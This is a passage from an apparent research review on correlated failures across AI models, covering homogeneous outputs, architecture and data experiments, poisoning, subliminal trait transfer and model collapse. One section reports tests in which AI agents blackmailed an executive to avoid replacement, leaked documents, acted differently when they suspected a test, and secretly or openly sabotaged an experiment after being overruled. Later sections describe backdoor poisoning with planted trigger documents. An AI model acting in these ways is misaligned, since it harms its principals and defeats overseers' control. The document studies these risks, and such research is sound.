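Schaeffer and colleagues also had a model label the content of the answers, which avoids the problems with embeddings. Of 2,150 metaphors about time from 43 of the models in the original study, 90% compared time to a river, as did 80.5% of 750 metaphors from a newer set of 15 models by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Models from different developers clearly favour the same image. However, time was among the least varied of the twelve topics they tried, and people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus.

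Without human answers to the same request, we cannot tell whether models give less varied answers than people or just reflect how similar people's answers are. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers to three requests, but suspected that AI had written most of what they received. Kim and colleagues, however, cite a 2025 study by Wenger and Kenett, which found that models' responses to creative tasks resemble one another much more than people's do.

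Some of the sameness can be avoided by changing the prompt. When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the request, for example by asking for startling imagery without clichés, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that the labelling model could classify. The number of distinct ideas did not rise reliably. A popular metaphor is not a mistake, so these results bear on systemic risk only if models also give similar answers on tasks where the common answer can be wrong.

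### Harmful conduct in simulated companies

In June 2025, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published a test of whether AI agents would act against the companies that used them. The test covered 16 models from developers including OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. In the main scenario, each model managed email at a fictional company, with instructions to promote American interests. The emails revealed that the company was changing direction, that it would replace the model that day, and that the executive responsible was having an affair, which the model could use to blackmail him.

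Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted blackmail in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. If a company had run these five models side by side in this situation, all five would have attempted blackmail together nearly half the time. Other models rarely did. GPT-4o's rate was 15%, Claude Haiku 3.5's was 10%, and Llama 4 Maverick's was zero until the testers added slightly to its instructions.

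Anthropic also varied the scenario. In one version, the company still planned to replace the model but had no conflict with its goals. In another, the model faced no threat but could leak confidential documents to a rival company that shared its goals. The models responded very differently:

| Model | Blackmail: replacement and conflicting goals | Blackmail: replacement only | Leak: conflicting goals only |
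|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | about 0% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% | 4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9% | about 0% | 76% |

Two models from the same developer can differ more than models from rival companies, whereas a single defect common to all the models would produce more uniform results. The table supports the weaker claim that many developers' training left models susceptible to harmful behavior under pressure, though the kind of pressure that triggers it varies.

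The scenarios were also contrived. Anthropic's testers repeatedly adjusted them to make two Claude models misbehave, and they closed off honest ways for a model to pursue its goal. When they removed both the threat and the conflict, the only harmful act was one leak by Llama 4 Maverick in 100 runs. At the time, Anthropic knew of no such case in real use. But the artificial setting may have made the models look safer than they are. When the testers told Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test, it attempted blackmail in 55% of the runs where it stated the situation was real and in 6.5% of those where it stated the situation was a test.

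According to a Jerusalem Post article on Anthropic's work, Claude models from Haiku 4.5 onward no longer attempt blackmail in these tests. This suggests that a developer can train the behaviour away without a new kind of network. The result is weaker evidence of how the models would behave in new situations, because Anthropic published the original test and a model may recognise it.

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for other failures in newer models from six developers. In one simulation, managers at an AI company had overruled a research agent's objection to an experiment. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered with the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did so in one run, and the other ten models never did in a combined 200 runs. Open interference was far more common. Models from all six developers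 sometimes blocked or changed the experiment without permission and then told the team. Lynch and colleagues had refined the scenario mainly on Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so another model's low rate may only mean that they didn't find the version of the scenario most likely to make it fail.

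## Does the similarity come from architecture, data or training?

Most of the models that Kim and colleagues compared are transformers, but they also learned from overlapping web text and went through similar post-training. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) note in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* that GPT, Llama, PaLM, Phi and Jamba all learned from parts of Common Crawl, an archive of web pages. Jamba isn't a pure transformer, so comparing it with Llama varies the architecture while keeping much of the training text the same.

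Statistics can't separate causes that always occur together, so researchers train models themselves and change one factor at a time. Leading models are too expensive to train this way, so most of the evidence comes from small ones.

### Shared training data

An early experiment of this kind appears in *Picking on the Same Person*, by Bommasani, Creel and colleagues. They wanted to know whether systems built from shared components fail the same people, which they call outcome homogenization. Their measure compares how often every system fails a person with how often that would happen by chance:

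H = (share of people whom all the systems fail) / (f₁ × f₂ × … × fₖ)

Here k is the number of systems and f₁ to fₖ are their separate failure rates. If three systems each fail 10% of people independently, all three fail the same 0.1% of people, and H is 1. If each still fails 10% but all three fail the same 2%, H is 20.

H depends on the failure rate as well as on the correlation ρ used earlier for the risk floor. For two systems with the same failure rate f, H = 1 + ρ(1 − f)/f. With a correlation of 0.5, H is 5.5 when each system fails 10% of people and 50.5 when each fails 1%. A change in H therefore shows a change in correlation only if the failure rates stay about the same.

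Bommasani and colleagues met that condition in their test of shared data. Using US census records, they built separate systems to predict whether a person had a job, how their income compared with the poverty line, and whether they had health insurance. They trained all three either on the same people's records or on separate random samples of the same size. The failure rates were nearly identical, but H was generally higher when the systems shared records. The pattern held across three datasets and four types of model, with some exceptions.

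However, the separate samples all came from the same survey, so the experiment measures the effect of learning from the same people but not the effect of relying on the same source. As the samples grew, the results for shared and separate samples converged, because two large random samples from one survey contain nearly the same patterns. Suppliers to the twenty hospitals described earlier therefore gain little diversity by drawing different patients from the same archives. Language models learn from such large samples of the web that the choice of source probably matters much more than which pages each developer collected.

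Sharing a foundation model gave mixed results. Bommasani and colleagues built systems to detect earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities. Some started from CLIP, a foundation model for images, while others used the same architecture but were trained only on the celebrity photographs. They expected the systems based on CLIP to fail the same people more often, but the systems trained only on the celebrity photographs had the higher H. Their explanation is that those systems picked up the quirks of that collection, while CLIP had already learned from a much larger and more varied one. If they are right, the experiment partly measured the effect of sharing data as well as the effect of sharing a model.

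Among the systems built on CLIP, H was higher when developers trained only a simple classifier on top of the foundation model than when they adjusted all of the model's weights. The same was true of RoBERTa, a language model. A third method changed only 0.08% of RoBERTa's weights, yet H was about as low as when all of them changed. The number of weights two systems share is therefore a poor guide to how often they fail together. In the language tests, each system read different texts, so H compares failure rates for men and women rather than for individuals.

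Li and colleagues trained image classifiers and small language models, keeping the architecture fixed while varying how much training data the models shared, from none to all. They then compared the models' representations, the lists of numbers that a network computes for each input. In most cases the representations grew more alike as the models shared more data.

They also varied the task while keeping the data the same. They trained two networks on identical images, each showing a coloured shape and a digit. When one network learned to name only the shape and the other only the digit, their representations differed more than when both learned to name the shape, digit and colour. Most language models have the same pre-training task, predicting the next token, which may also contribute to their similarity. Li and colleagues did not test whether the networks made the same mistakes.

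### Replacing attention

To test whether architecture causes the similarity, researchers need to compare transformers with a different kind of network trained on the same text. The main candidates are state-space models such as Mamba. A transformer's attention can draw on every earlier token, while a state-space model keeps a fixed-size summary that it updates with each new token. Researchers have trained Mamba models and a family of transformers called Pythia on the same text collection, split into tokens in the same way.

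In *From Architecture to Output*, Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026) gave 200 obscure factual questions to the largest model in each of these families, both with 2.8 billion weights. Each model got three right, and both gave false answers to 182 of the questions. Chance alone would produce about that much overlap, because Pythia gave false answers to 187 questions and Mamba to 195 (187 × 195 / 200 ≈ 182). The test was too hard to show whether the models tend to fail on the same questions.

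Their other test is more informative. Each model read a short text with one false statement, such as that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and then answered a question about it. The test had 666 items. The table leaves out the smallest pair, which often failed to read the statement.

| Pair (transformer / Mamba) | Transformer repeated the falsehood | Mamba repeated it | Both repeated it | Share of the transformer's cases that Mamba avoided |
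|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M / 370M | 646 | 427 | 418 | 35% |
| 1B / 790M | 653 | 542 | 540 | 17% |
| 1.4B / 1.4B | 648 | 186 | 186 | 71% |
| 2.8B / 2.8B | 650 | 566 | 560 | 14% |

Mamba repeated the falsehood less often in every pair of models. The gap remained when Sadi and colleagues counted only facts that both models knew, so differences in knowledge don't explain it. Four transformers outside the Pythia family repeated the falsehood at least 98.8% of the time. The tendency therefore seems to be associated with the architecture, regardless of who trains the model.

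The benefit to a buyer of adding a Mamba model is much less clear. The version with 1.4 billion weights would have disagreed with the transformer on most of the false answers, but the version with 2.8 billion would have disagreed on only one in seven. These Mamba models share a design and a text collection, so something else, perhaps size or the course of a particular training run, also has a large effect.

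It's also debatable whether repeating the planted statement is a mistake. Sadi and colleagues began each test with worked examples that included an instruction to answer only from the text. A firm that wants a chatbot to follow its own documents would prefer the transformer's behaviour, at least when the documents are right. The experiment shows that the two architectures differ in how much they rely on a text over stored knowledge, but not which makes fewer errors in ordinary use.

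Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026), in *Global Divergence, Local Convergence*, found that transformers and state-space models arrange their internal representations differently overall. In a transformer, much of the variation between tokens lies along a single direction, while a Mamba model spreads it over many. In Jamba2, a hybrid of the two, each attention layer pushes the representations towards one direction and the Mamba layers after it spread them out again. Because the contrast appears within one network, trained on one set of data, it is good evidence that attention causes the difference.

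The two types of model look alike on a smaller scale. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz took 10,000 tokens and found the ten nearest neighbours of each, the tokens with the most similar representations. Many of these neighbours were the same in the Pythia and Mamba models. Much of this local structure therefore remains when the architecture changes but the text does not, which suggests that the text, the prediction task or both can produce it.

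But this local agreement may have little to do with errors. Pythia's neighbours already matched those of the finished Mamba model after about 4% of Pythia's training, when it still had most of its learning ahead of it. So two models can have similar neighbourhoods and still make quite different mistakes.

Rithin Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026) have a stronger-sounding result in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*. They used software to split each model's representations into thousands of features, each of which responds to some pattern in the text, and report that 99.98% of a small Mamba model's features have a close match in a small Pythia model. But they counted a match as close if the two features were active together on more than 35% of the tokens where either was active. They chose that threshold after seeing the overlaps, which ranged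 from 23% to only 41% for the best pair. They also didn't measure how much unrelated features overlap, so the 99.98% can't be distinguished from chance.

*Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (2025) suggests that transformers and Mamba recall facts differently. Blocking the flow of information between chosen tokens revealed patterns shared by several transformers, including a heavy reliance on the first position in the text. Mamba's patterns were different, even when the comparison covered only facts that all the models recalled correctly. Models can therefore reach similar answers through different internal processes, which could fail on different inputs.

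### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Some researchers expect models to become more alike whatever their architecture. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh, Cheung and co-authors proposed that capable networks, even those trained on different kinds of data, are converging on one statistical model of reality. They give three reasons: fewer representations work for a network that must do many tasks, a larger network is more likely to find a good one, and networks tend towards simple solutions.

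Their best-known evidence compares models trained only on text with models trained only on images. They took about a thousand pictures with captions and checked whether captions that are neighbours in a language model belong to pictures that are neighbours in an image model. The better a language model predicted text, the more its neighbours agreed with those of the image models. The highest agreement was about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. With ten neighbours each, chance would give about 0.01, so the agreement is well above chance, but most neighbours still differ.

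Convergence adds to shared risk only if models converge on a wrong picture, for instance because nobody recorded certain patients properly. Huh and co-authors measured agreement between models, not accuracy, so their evidence can't show whether that picture is wrong.

In 2026 Gröger, Wen and Brbić, in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, challenged the measurements. One common measure, centered kernel alignment, takes every pair of inputs and compares how similar they are in one model with how similar they are in the other. It rises with the size of the network even when two representations have nothing to do with each other. For random representations that give each of n inputs a list of d numbers, the expected score is roughly:

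d / (d + n)

With 1,000 inputs, two unrelated networks that use 1,000 numbers per input score about 0.5 for similarity, and two that use 4,000 score about 0.8. A researcher who tested larger and larger networks on the same inputs would therefore see the score rise even if the networks weren't becoming more similar. The chance level for shared neighbours depends only on the number of neighbours and inputs, so it doesn't rise with network size.

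The corrected results fit that arithmetic. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) report in *From Plato to Aristotle* that correcting for chance largely removes the growth of centered kernel alignment with model size but preserves the growth in shared neighbours. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed a narrower "Aristotelian" hypothesis, in which models' representations converge on which things are close to one another but not on the overall arrangement. This resembles what Ben-Artzy and Schwartz found when they compared architectures.

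Philosophers have also objected to the explanation. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that models' representations align but denies that they could converge on reality, because events in the world are not representations. This objection does not dispute the measured agreement, but it weakens the inference that models must agree because they have found the truth. Shared training text and a shared task could also explain the agreement.

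### Changing how a system learns

Most language models learn to write from left to right. Diffusion language models instead learn to restore text in which many tokens have been hidden or scrambled, and they do this over several rounds. Many of them are still transformers, so comparing them with left-to-right models tests the effect of the training task more than that of the architecture.

*Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compares a small left-to-right model with a small diffusion model of the same dimensions, trained on the same data for the same number of steps. Each model produced 1,000 texts. Of the diffusion model's texts, 93.4% had a unique opening, compared with 3.3% of the left-to-right model's. The diffusion model's texts were less fluent. The result shows that the training task can strongly affect how varied one model's texts are. The comparison included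 only one small model of each kind, so it does not show whether two diffusion models would agree less with each other than two left-to-right models would.

The weights a model starts from also affect how similar it is to other models. *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs* (Raghavv Goel, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2026) compares three models: Qwen2.5, which writes from left to right; LLaDA, a diffusion model trained from scratch; and Dream-7B, which began with Qwen2.5's weights and was then trained on the diffusion task. LLaDA's early layers barely changed its representations, and it kept 94% of its score on school mathematics when the researchers skipped six layers. Qwen2.5 kept only 42% when they skipped four. Dream-7B's internal patterns stayed close to Qwen2.5's despite the new training task, so a buyer who chose it for its different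 method would get a model that still works much like Qwen2.5. It is less certain that the training task explains the differences between LLaDA and Qwen2.5, because their training data also differ.

A larger change in how AI systems learn can alter what happens in a market. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues simulated investors in a mutual fund in *Ex Machina*, a working paper published by the European Central Bank that gives only their own views. Each investor decides whether to withdraw early or stay. If many leave, the fund has to sell assets at a loss, which hurts those who stay, so fear of a run can cause one.

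Some of the simulated investors used Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that estimates the reward from each action and updates the estimate after every attempt. Others were language models that reasoned about the situation. When the fund's investment could default, the Q-learning investors withdrew their money too often, even when leaving it in would have earned more on average. Anand and colleagues attribute this to the "hot stove effect", in which someone who burns a hand once avoids the stove even when it's cold.

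Suppose leaving always pays 1, while staying pays 1.5 four times out of five and nothing the rest of the time, an average of 1.2. An investor who correctly values staying at 1.2 gets 0 after a default and averages that with the old estimate. The new estimate is 0.6, below the value of leaving. The investor now leaves almost every time, and so rarely sees the results that would correct the mistake. A thousand investors who learn this way will mostly end up too cautious.

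The language-model investors largely ignored the default risk, which is the right choice in economic theory when average returns stay the same. They had trouble when the best choice depended on what everyone else would do. Given identical prompts, they formed different beliefs about the other investors, so some left the fund and others stayed. When each received slightly different private information about the fund, their beliefs became more alike and they behaved much as theory predicts.

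These results complicate the usual argument about monoculture. Agents that share only a learning rule and an environment can make the same costly mistake, while language-model agents with the same instructions can disagree. Anand and colleagues conclude that AI architecture matters greatly for financial stability, but by "architecture" they mean the whole way a system reaches decisions, including its prior knowledge. Their comparison covers only one simplified game, and it can't show how a state-space model would behave in place of a transformer.

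### Post-training and the loss of variety

*Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* (Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran, 2024) compared the variety in models' output with the variety in their training data. Models asked to review books that had divided human readers wrote overwhelmingly positive reviews. Their code also varied less than code written by people, though this was partly useful because the models more often produced efficient solutions. Different prompts and more random sampling did not restore the variety. The results pointed to post-training as the likely main cause.

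*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and co-authors, 2025) offers a mechanism. People who rate answers tend to prefer familiar text, even when a less familiar answer is just as good. Suppose a rater's score equals an answer's true quality plus α times the logarithm of its probability under the pre-trained model. Post-training usually rewards high scores and penalises the model for moving away from its pre-trained version, with a penalty of strength β. For answers of equal quality, the best trade-off is:

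new probability ∝ (old probability)^γ, where γ = 1 + α/β

If raters have any preference for familiar text, γ is above 1, and the most common answer becomes even more common. For example, suppose a pre-trained model uses three equally good metaphors 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. With γ = 3, the shares become 78%, 17% and 5%.

The same calculation suggests how post-training could make different companies' models more alike. Suppose two pre-trained models both give three answers 50%, 30% and 20% of the time because they were trained on similar text. They agree 38% of the time before this post-training and 64% of the time after it. If their most common answers had differed at the start, the same post-training could have made them agree less often. The extra agreement in this example depends on the data and post-training together, so it can't be divided into a share for each.

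Zhang and co-authors also found a way to recover some of the lost variety. A user asks for five jokes and the probability of each, instead of just one joke. In creative writing, this gave 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety as a direct request, without further training. Post-training had evidently not erased the less common answers from the models. The method helps most where many answers are acceptable. When every model has learned the same falsehood about a factual question, asking for five answers will help only if the right one is among them.

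### The experiment that is missing

Nobody can yet say how much of the similarity between leading models' errors comes from architecture, data or training. Experiments most directly support shared data as a cause of different systems failing the same people, but those experiments used simple prediction systems. In small language models, replacing the attention mechanism removed between 14% and 71% of one kind of false answer but left much of the local structure of representations unchanged. Post-training narrows the range of what a single model says, but its effect on agreement between different companies' models is mostly inferred.

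A better experiment would vary architecture, data and training at once. Researchers could train transformers and state-space models on two text collections with as little in common as possible, then give each model one of two kinds of post-training. That makes eight combinations, or sixteen models if each is trained twice from different random starting weights. Every model would answer the same questions. Researchers would check the answer keys for errors and collect human answers to see which wrong options tempt people as well as models.

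The repeated runs would show how similar errors are when only chance differs. If agreement on wrong answers fell sharply between models trained on different text, buyers would have reason to ask suppliers about their sources. If it fell only when the architecture changed, a second transformer from another company would offer little protection. If it stayed high across all sixteen, the cause would have to be something they all shared, such as the difficulty of the questions or training on human writing.

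The Pythia and Mamba families show that such matched training is possible for models with up to about 3 billion weights. Finding two separate text collections would be harder, because websites copy one another and different writers repeat the same misconceptions. The results also might not carry over to the largest models.

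## How do defects pass from one model to another during training?

Two models can share a fault because they learned from the same text. A fault can also pass from one model to another, because developers now use earlier models to help build new ones. They collect web pages that chatbots wrote, use models to rate answers, train small models to imitate large ones, and sell many adjusted versions of one base model (the model that pre-training produces).

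| Step | What the next model takes over | Who could notice a defect |
|---|---|---|
| Web text to base model | Errors and planted text in the pages | The developer, if it knows what to search for among billions of pages |
| Ratings to post-trained model | The preferences of the people or models that rated the answers | Whoever compiled the ratings, though each rating may look ordinary |
| One model's outputs to another model | The answers, and sometimes traits that the answers never mention | The second model's developer, who may not know how the first one was trained |
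| Base model to customised version | The weights themselves | Mainly the base model's developer, since customers rarely see the training data |

### Planted documents

An attacker can corrupt a base model by planting text on web pages that developers collect. The usual aim is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a trigger phrase. Researchers had generally assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the training data, which would make larger models harder to corrupt.

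Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents into the training text, designed to teach the model to produce gibberish after a trigger. At every model size, 250 documents were enough to teach this behavior, but 100 were not.

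Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's. If the attack had needed the same share at both sizes, the largest model would have required about 5,400 documents. In post-training, success also depended mainly on the number of corrupted examples, even when the researchers increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

Many developers train on the same web archives, so one set of planted documents could reach several base models that share no weights. Ordinary testing would probably miss the problem, because the corrupted models behaved normally without the trigger.

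Souly and colleagues did not test whether such a backdoor survives a commercial model's post-training, and they describe earlier findings on this as inconclusive. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and teaching an agent to take harmful actions in a particular setting might need many more documents. The researchers also put the documents straight into the training set, but a real attacker would have to get them past the developer's filters.

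This weakness persists in practice in models trained on open web text. It appeared at every model size tested, but nobody has proved that it is unavoidable. It comes from training on unchecked examples, and it can arise even when developers don't reuse one another's models. A developer could avoid most of it by training only on vetted documents, but would then have far less text to use.

### Ratings that carry a preference

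Post-training often uses preference pairs, which are two answers to the same question with one marked as better. Raters' tastes pass into the model this way, as with the preference for familiar text described earlier. A developer's choice of which pairs to keep can also pass on a trait, even if every pair is genuine.

Lawrence Feng's 2026 post *Subliminal learning happens at every rank* tests a selection method devised by Aden-Ali and co-authors. It scores each pair by how much an instruction such as "you love owls" strengthens a model's preference for the better answer:

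score = [log P(better | instruction) − log P(worse | instruction)] − [log P(better) − log P(worse)]

Here P is the probability the model assigns to an answer. If the two answers are equally likely without the instruction, but the better one is twice as likely with it, the score is log 2, or about 0.69. Feng kept the top 5% of pairs from a large collection and trained a small model on them. The model mentioned owls more often in its stories after this training, although it had never received the instruction.

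Someone who read the selected pairs one by one might find nothing wrong, because the signal lies in which pairs were selected. They would be more likely to spot it by comparing those pairs with the full collection. Feng selected the pairs deliberately, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary filtering passes on a trait by accident. Developers can avoid passing on a trait deliberately, because they can control how they select their data.

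### Traits hidden in unrelated data

In distillation, developers train a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a "teacher", usually to get a cheaper model. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud et al., 2025) reported that a student can pick up traits that those outputs never mention. The researchers gave a teacher a trait, for instance by instructing it to love owls, and had it continue lists of random numbers. They filtered out any reference to the trait, then trained a copy of the teacher's original model on the rest. This student favoured owls more than a control student trained on numbers from an unmodified model. The effect also appeared when the teacher produced computer code or written reasoning instead of numbers, and when the trait was a harmful tendency.

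van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the animal experiment and extended it. They trained each student on 10,000 outputs. One student, based on Qwen2.5-7B, learned from unrelated data produced by a teacher that favoured Donald Trump. Asked for its favourite politician, it named him in about 78% of answers, compared with 0.06% for the control. But Qwen students became less likely to name elephants, dogs and tigers after training on data from teachers that loved those animals. Ministral-8B, a French model, showed almost no effect for any trait.

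Cloud and co-authors also gave a mathematical reason to expect transfer when teacher and student start from the same weights. Suppose a small amount of training changes the teacher's weights by Δ. On any input, the teacher's output then changes by about JΔ, where J records how strongly each weight affects each output. The student now takes one training step of size η to bring its output closer to the teacher's, measured by squared error. That step changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJΔ. Multiplying the two changes together shows whether they point in similar directions:

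Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

The result can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher's change, whatever the input is about.

Suppose a teacher model and a student model start with the same two weights, a and b. Each model's output on number tasks is a + b, and its preference for owls is b. Training raises the teacher's b by 0.1, which also raises its number output by 0.1. A student that learns to match only the number output will raise a and b by 0.05 each, because both weights affect that output equally. The student therefore gains half the teacher's added preference for owls. If the student's preference had depended only on a third weight that didn't affect its number output, imitating the teacher's numbers would have left the preference unchanged.

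In principle, a student that starts from the teacher's original weights and takes small steps towards its outputs cannot avoid this tendency. It need not develop a visible trait, however, because ‖JΔ‖² can be zero or tiny. The argument also doesn't cover the experiments, which trained students at length on sampled numbers.

### How much depends on a shared starting model?

Xie and Hu (2026) note in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* that Cloud and co-authors found no transfer when teacher and student came from different base models. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested for transfer again with small models from two families, Pythia and OLMo. They trained students under many settings and counted how many acquired a stronger preference for the target animal than any control student had. The last column gives the typical gain among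 those students only.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among them (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, different starting weights and training text | 37% | 2.5 |
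| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

The effect does not require a shared starting model, but it is usually much weaker without one. Transfer between different Pythia models tended to be strongest after long training that damaged the student's command of language.

The results for different sizes matter most for making cheaper models. A smaller network can't start from a larger one's weights, because it has fewer of them. The strong effect is more likely when a company uses one version of a model to produce training data for another version.

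Tang and colleagues found more consistent transfer with another form of distillation, in which the student writes text and learns from the probabilities the teacher gives to every possible next token. A preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. Much of this transfer can be explained by the teacher's probabilities, which covered the word "bear" even though the text never mentioned bears. When the method used only the teacher's most likely tokens, leaving out animal names sharply reduced transfer, and almost none remained when a small Pythia model taught a larger one.

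Researchers also disagree about how fragile the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that it disappeared when they adjusted all of a student model's weights. It appeared only with LoRA, a method that saves computing resources by training a small add-on to the weights. Feng replied that adjusting all the weights can also produce the effect, with a suitable learning rate and up to a million examples instead of 10,000.

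Nief and colleagues' other finding, which is harder to dismiss, is that a trait passed from teacher to student can depend on the instruction used in training. They trained a student model to continue number sequences from a wolf-loving teacher model, under a standing instruction that began "You are ChatGPT". With that instruction, the student named wolves in 97.9% of answers. With no instruction the figure was 13%, close to the untrained model's 8.9%, and with an instruction that called the model Qwen it was 0.9%. A developer who tested the student under only one instruction could easily miss the trait.

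A student model may also absorb more than its answers show. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that training on numbers alone moved a student's internal representations of unrelated images towards the teacher's trait in 53 of 56 cases. This happened even when the trait was hatred of something. Students of teachers that hated owls never named owls as their favourite animal, so their answers gave no sign of the change.

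Inspecting training data for hidden traits gives mixed results. A simple classifier that Van der Weijden and colleagues trained to tell a panda-loving teacher's numbers from ordinary ones scored 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing. But *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes an automated search over wordings that approximately recovered teachers' hidden instructions from their data, even when the data had little effect on students. A developer who suspects a problem may therefore be able to find it, although *Measuring subliminal trait transfer with confusion matrices* notes that no method yet reliably predicts which traits will transfer.

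A developer can avoid the strong form of subliminal learning by taking training data from a teacher with a different base model, though this may mean giving up the best available teacher. Disrupting the data is less dependable. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites experiments in which shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text destroyed the signal. But in Tang and colleagues' Pythia models, random numbers drawn at the same frequencies as the teacher's still produced 40% to 92% of the effect. The weaker transfer between unrelated models seems to persist in practice, at least in the small models tested so far.

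### Customised versions of one base model

Gradient training, the repeated small adjustment of weights to reduce error, lets a student model absorb more from a teacher model than the training data appears to contain. The effect is strong when both models start from the same base model, which is common because developers reuse base models. Reuse also spreads defects more directly. A customised version starts with the base model's weights and therefore all of its faults, however the developer produced those weights.

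Further training may remove some of these faults. Clean training weakened the language-switching backdoor, but Souly and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Zhang and co-authors which suggests that gibberish backdoors can survive two common forms of post-training. A firm that customises a model for legal work will mostly test it on legal work, so it is unlikely to find a trigger phrase by chance.

The base model's developer could warn its customers if it knew about the fault and who they were, but it may not know either when anyone can download the model. Public records of a model's origins can also be wrong. Tang and colleagues found that a published set of Pythia models lacked the different starting weights they were supposed to have, and had to retrain two of them. A firm can avoid inheriting a base model's defects through copied weights by choosing another base model or training its own,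 but most firms can't afford to train one.

### Model collapse

Defects can also pass from one model to another when developers train new models on web text that earlier models wrote. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "model collapse" for what happens when each model learns from the previous one's output. At first, models lose information about rare cases. Later, their output bears little resemblance to the original data and often has much less variety.

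"AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data" identifies three causes of the defects that build up when models learn from earlier models' output: each model sees a limited sample, its network can't represent the data perfectly, and its training procedure is imperfect. The limited sample alone can eliminate rare cases. Suppose one in 1,000 emergency records describes a heart attack without chest pain, and each new model learns only from 1,000 records generated by the last. The chance that the first sample contains no such record is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%. Once the case has disappeared, no later model can recover it. If the process continues forever, only one type of record survives, with a 1 in 1,000 chance that it is this one.

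Overall variety falls much more slowly. Measured as the chance that two randomly chosen records differ, it shrinks on average by 1/1,000 each generation and would take about 690 generations to halve. Sampling alone would take far longer with the very large datasets behind language models, so any rapid collapse must come mostly from the other two causes or from how people select the output.

Shumailov and colleagues proved that simple statistical models eventually lose all variety when each generation learns from only a fixed amount of data from the one before. These models only calculate an average and a spread, so this collapse doesn't require gradient training or a shared base model. The team also trained a small language model repeatedly on its own output. Its performance fell, but only slightly when each generation kept a random 10% of the original data.

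The main reply to the claim that models degrade when trained on earlier models' output is *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024). It argued that new text on the web adds to the old text rather than replacing it. The researchers trained series of small language models on children's stories. Error rose when each generation's output replaced the earlier data, but stayed level or fell when the output was added to that data. With images of faces, error rose slowly even when the output was added, and details such as glasses disappeared.

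They also proved the difference for linear models, which predict by adding up weighted inputs. If the data are replaced each time, every generation adds the same amount of squared error, so ten generations produce ten times the error of the first. If the data accumulate, the tenth batch is only a tenth of the total. Its random error moves the model a tenth as far and adds a hundredth as much squared error. The total is then proportional to:

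1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …

The error comes to about 1.55 after ten generations and never exceeds 1.65. This bound depends on keeping the old data. If each generation instead trains on a larger dataset made entirely of the latest model's output, the error grows slowly but without limit.

*When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) covers a broader class of models and shows that, under standard statistical assumptions, accumulating data prevents collapse even as the share of real data approaches zero, provided the samples are large enough. Without those assumptions, collapse can happen arbitrarily fast, though the paper's examples of this are artificial.

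In its survey section, *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof by Dohmatob and co-authors that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. This seems to contradict the finding that a model's error can stay bounded, but both can be true because bounded error can still stop falling. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) adds that a model trained on accumulated data can end up worse than one trained only on real data.

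Much of the dispute is about how to define model collapse. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions across 28 papers, ranging from any increase in error to error that grows forever. Their paper shares an author with the 2024 reply. They conclude that ordinary practice can avoid the most catastrophic versions, but they consider the loss of rare cases a real threat that could most harm marginalised groups.

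In principle, developers can therefore avoid complete collapse by keeping real data. It is less clear whether they can avoid losing rare cases. Careful selection can make synthetic data useful, but *Learning from Synthetic Data* (2026) points out that developers can't be certain where any given example came from. Old archives also contain nothing about a new disease or law, so developers may have no text on recent subjects that clearly predates chatbots.

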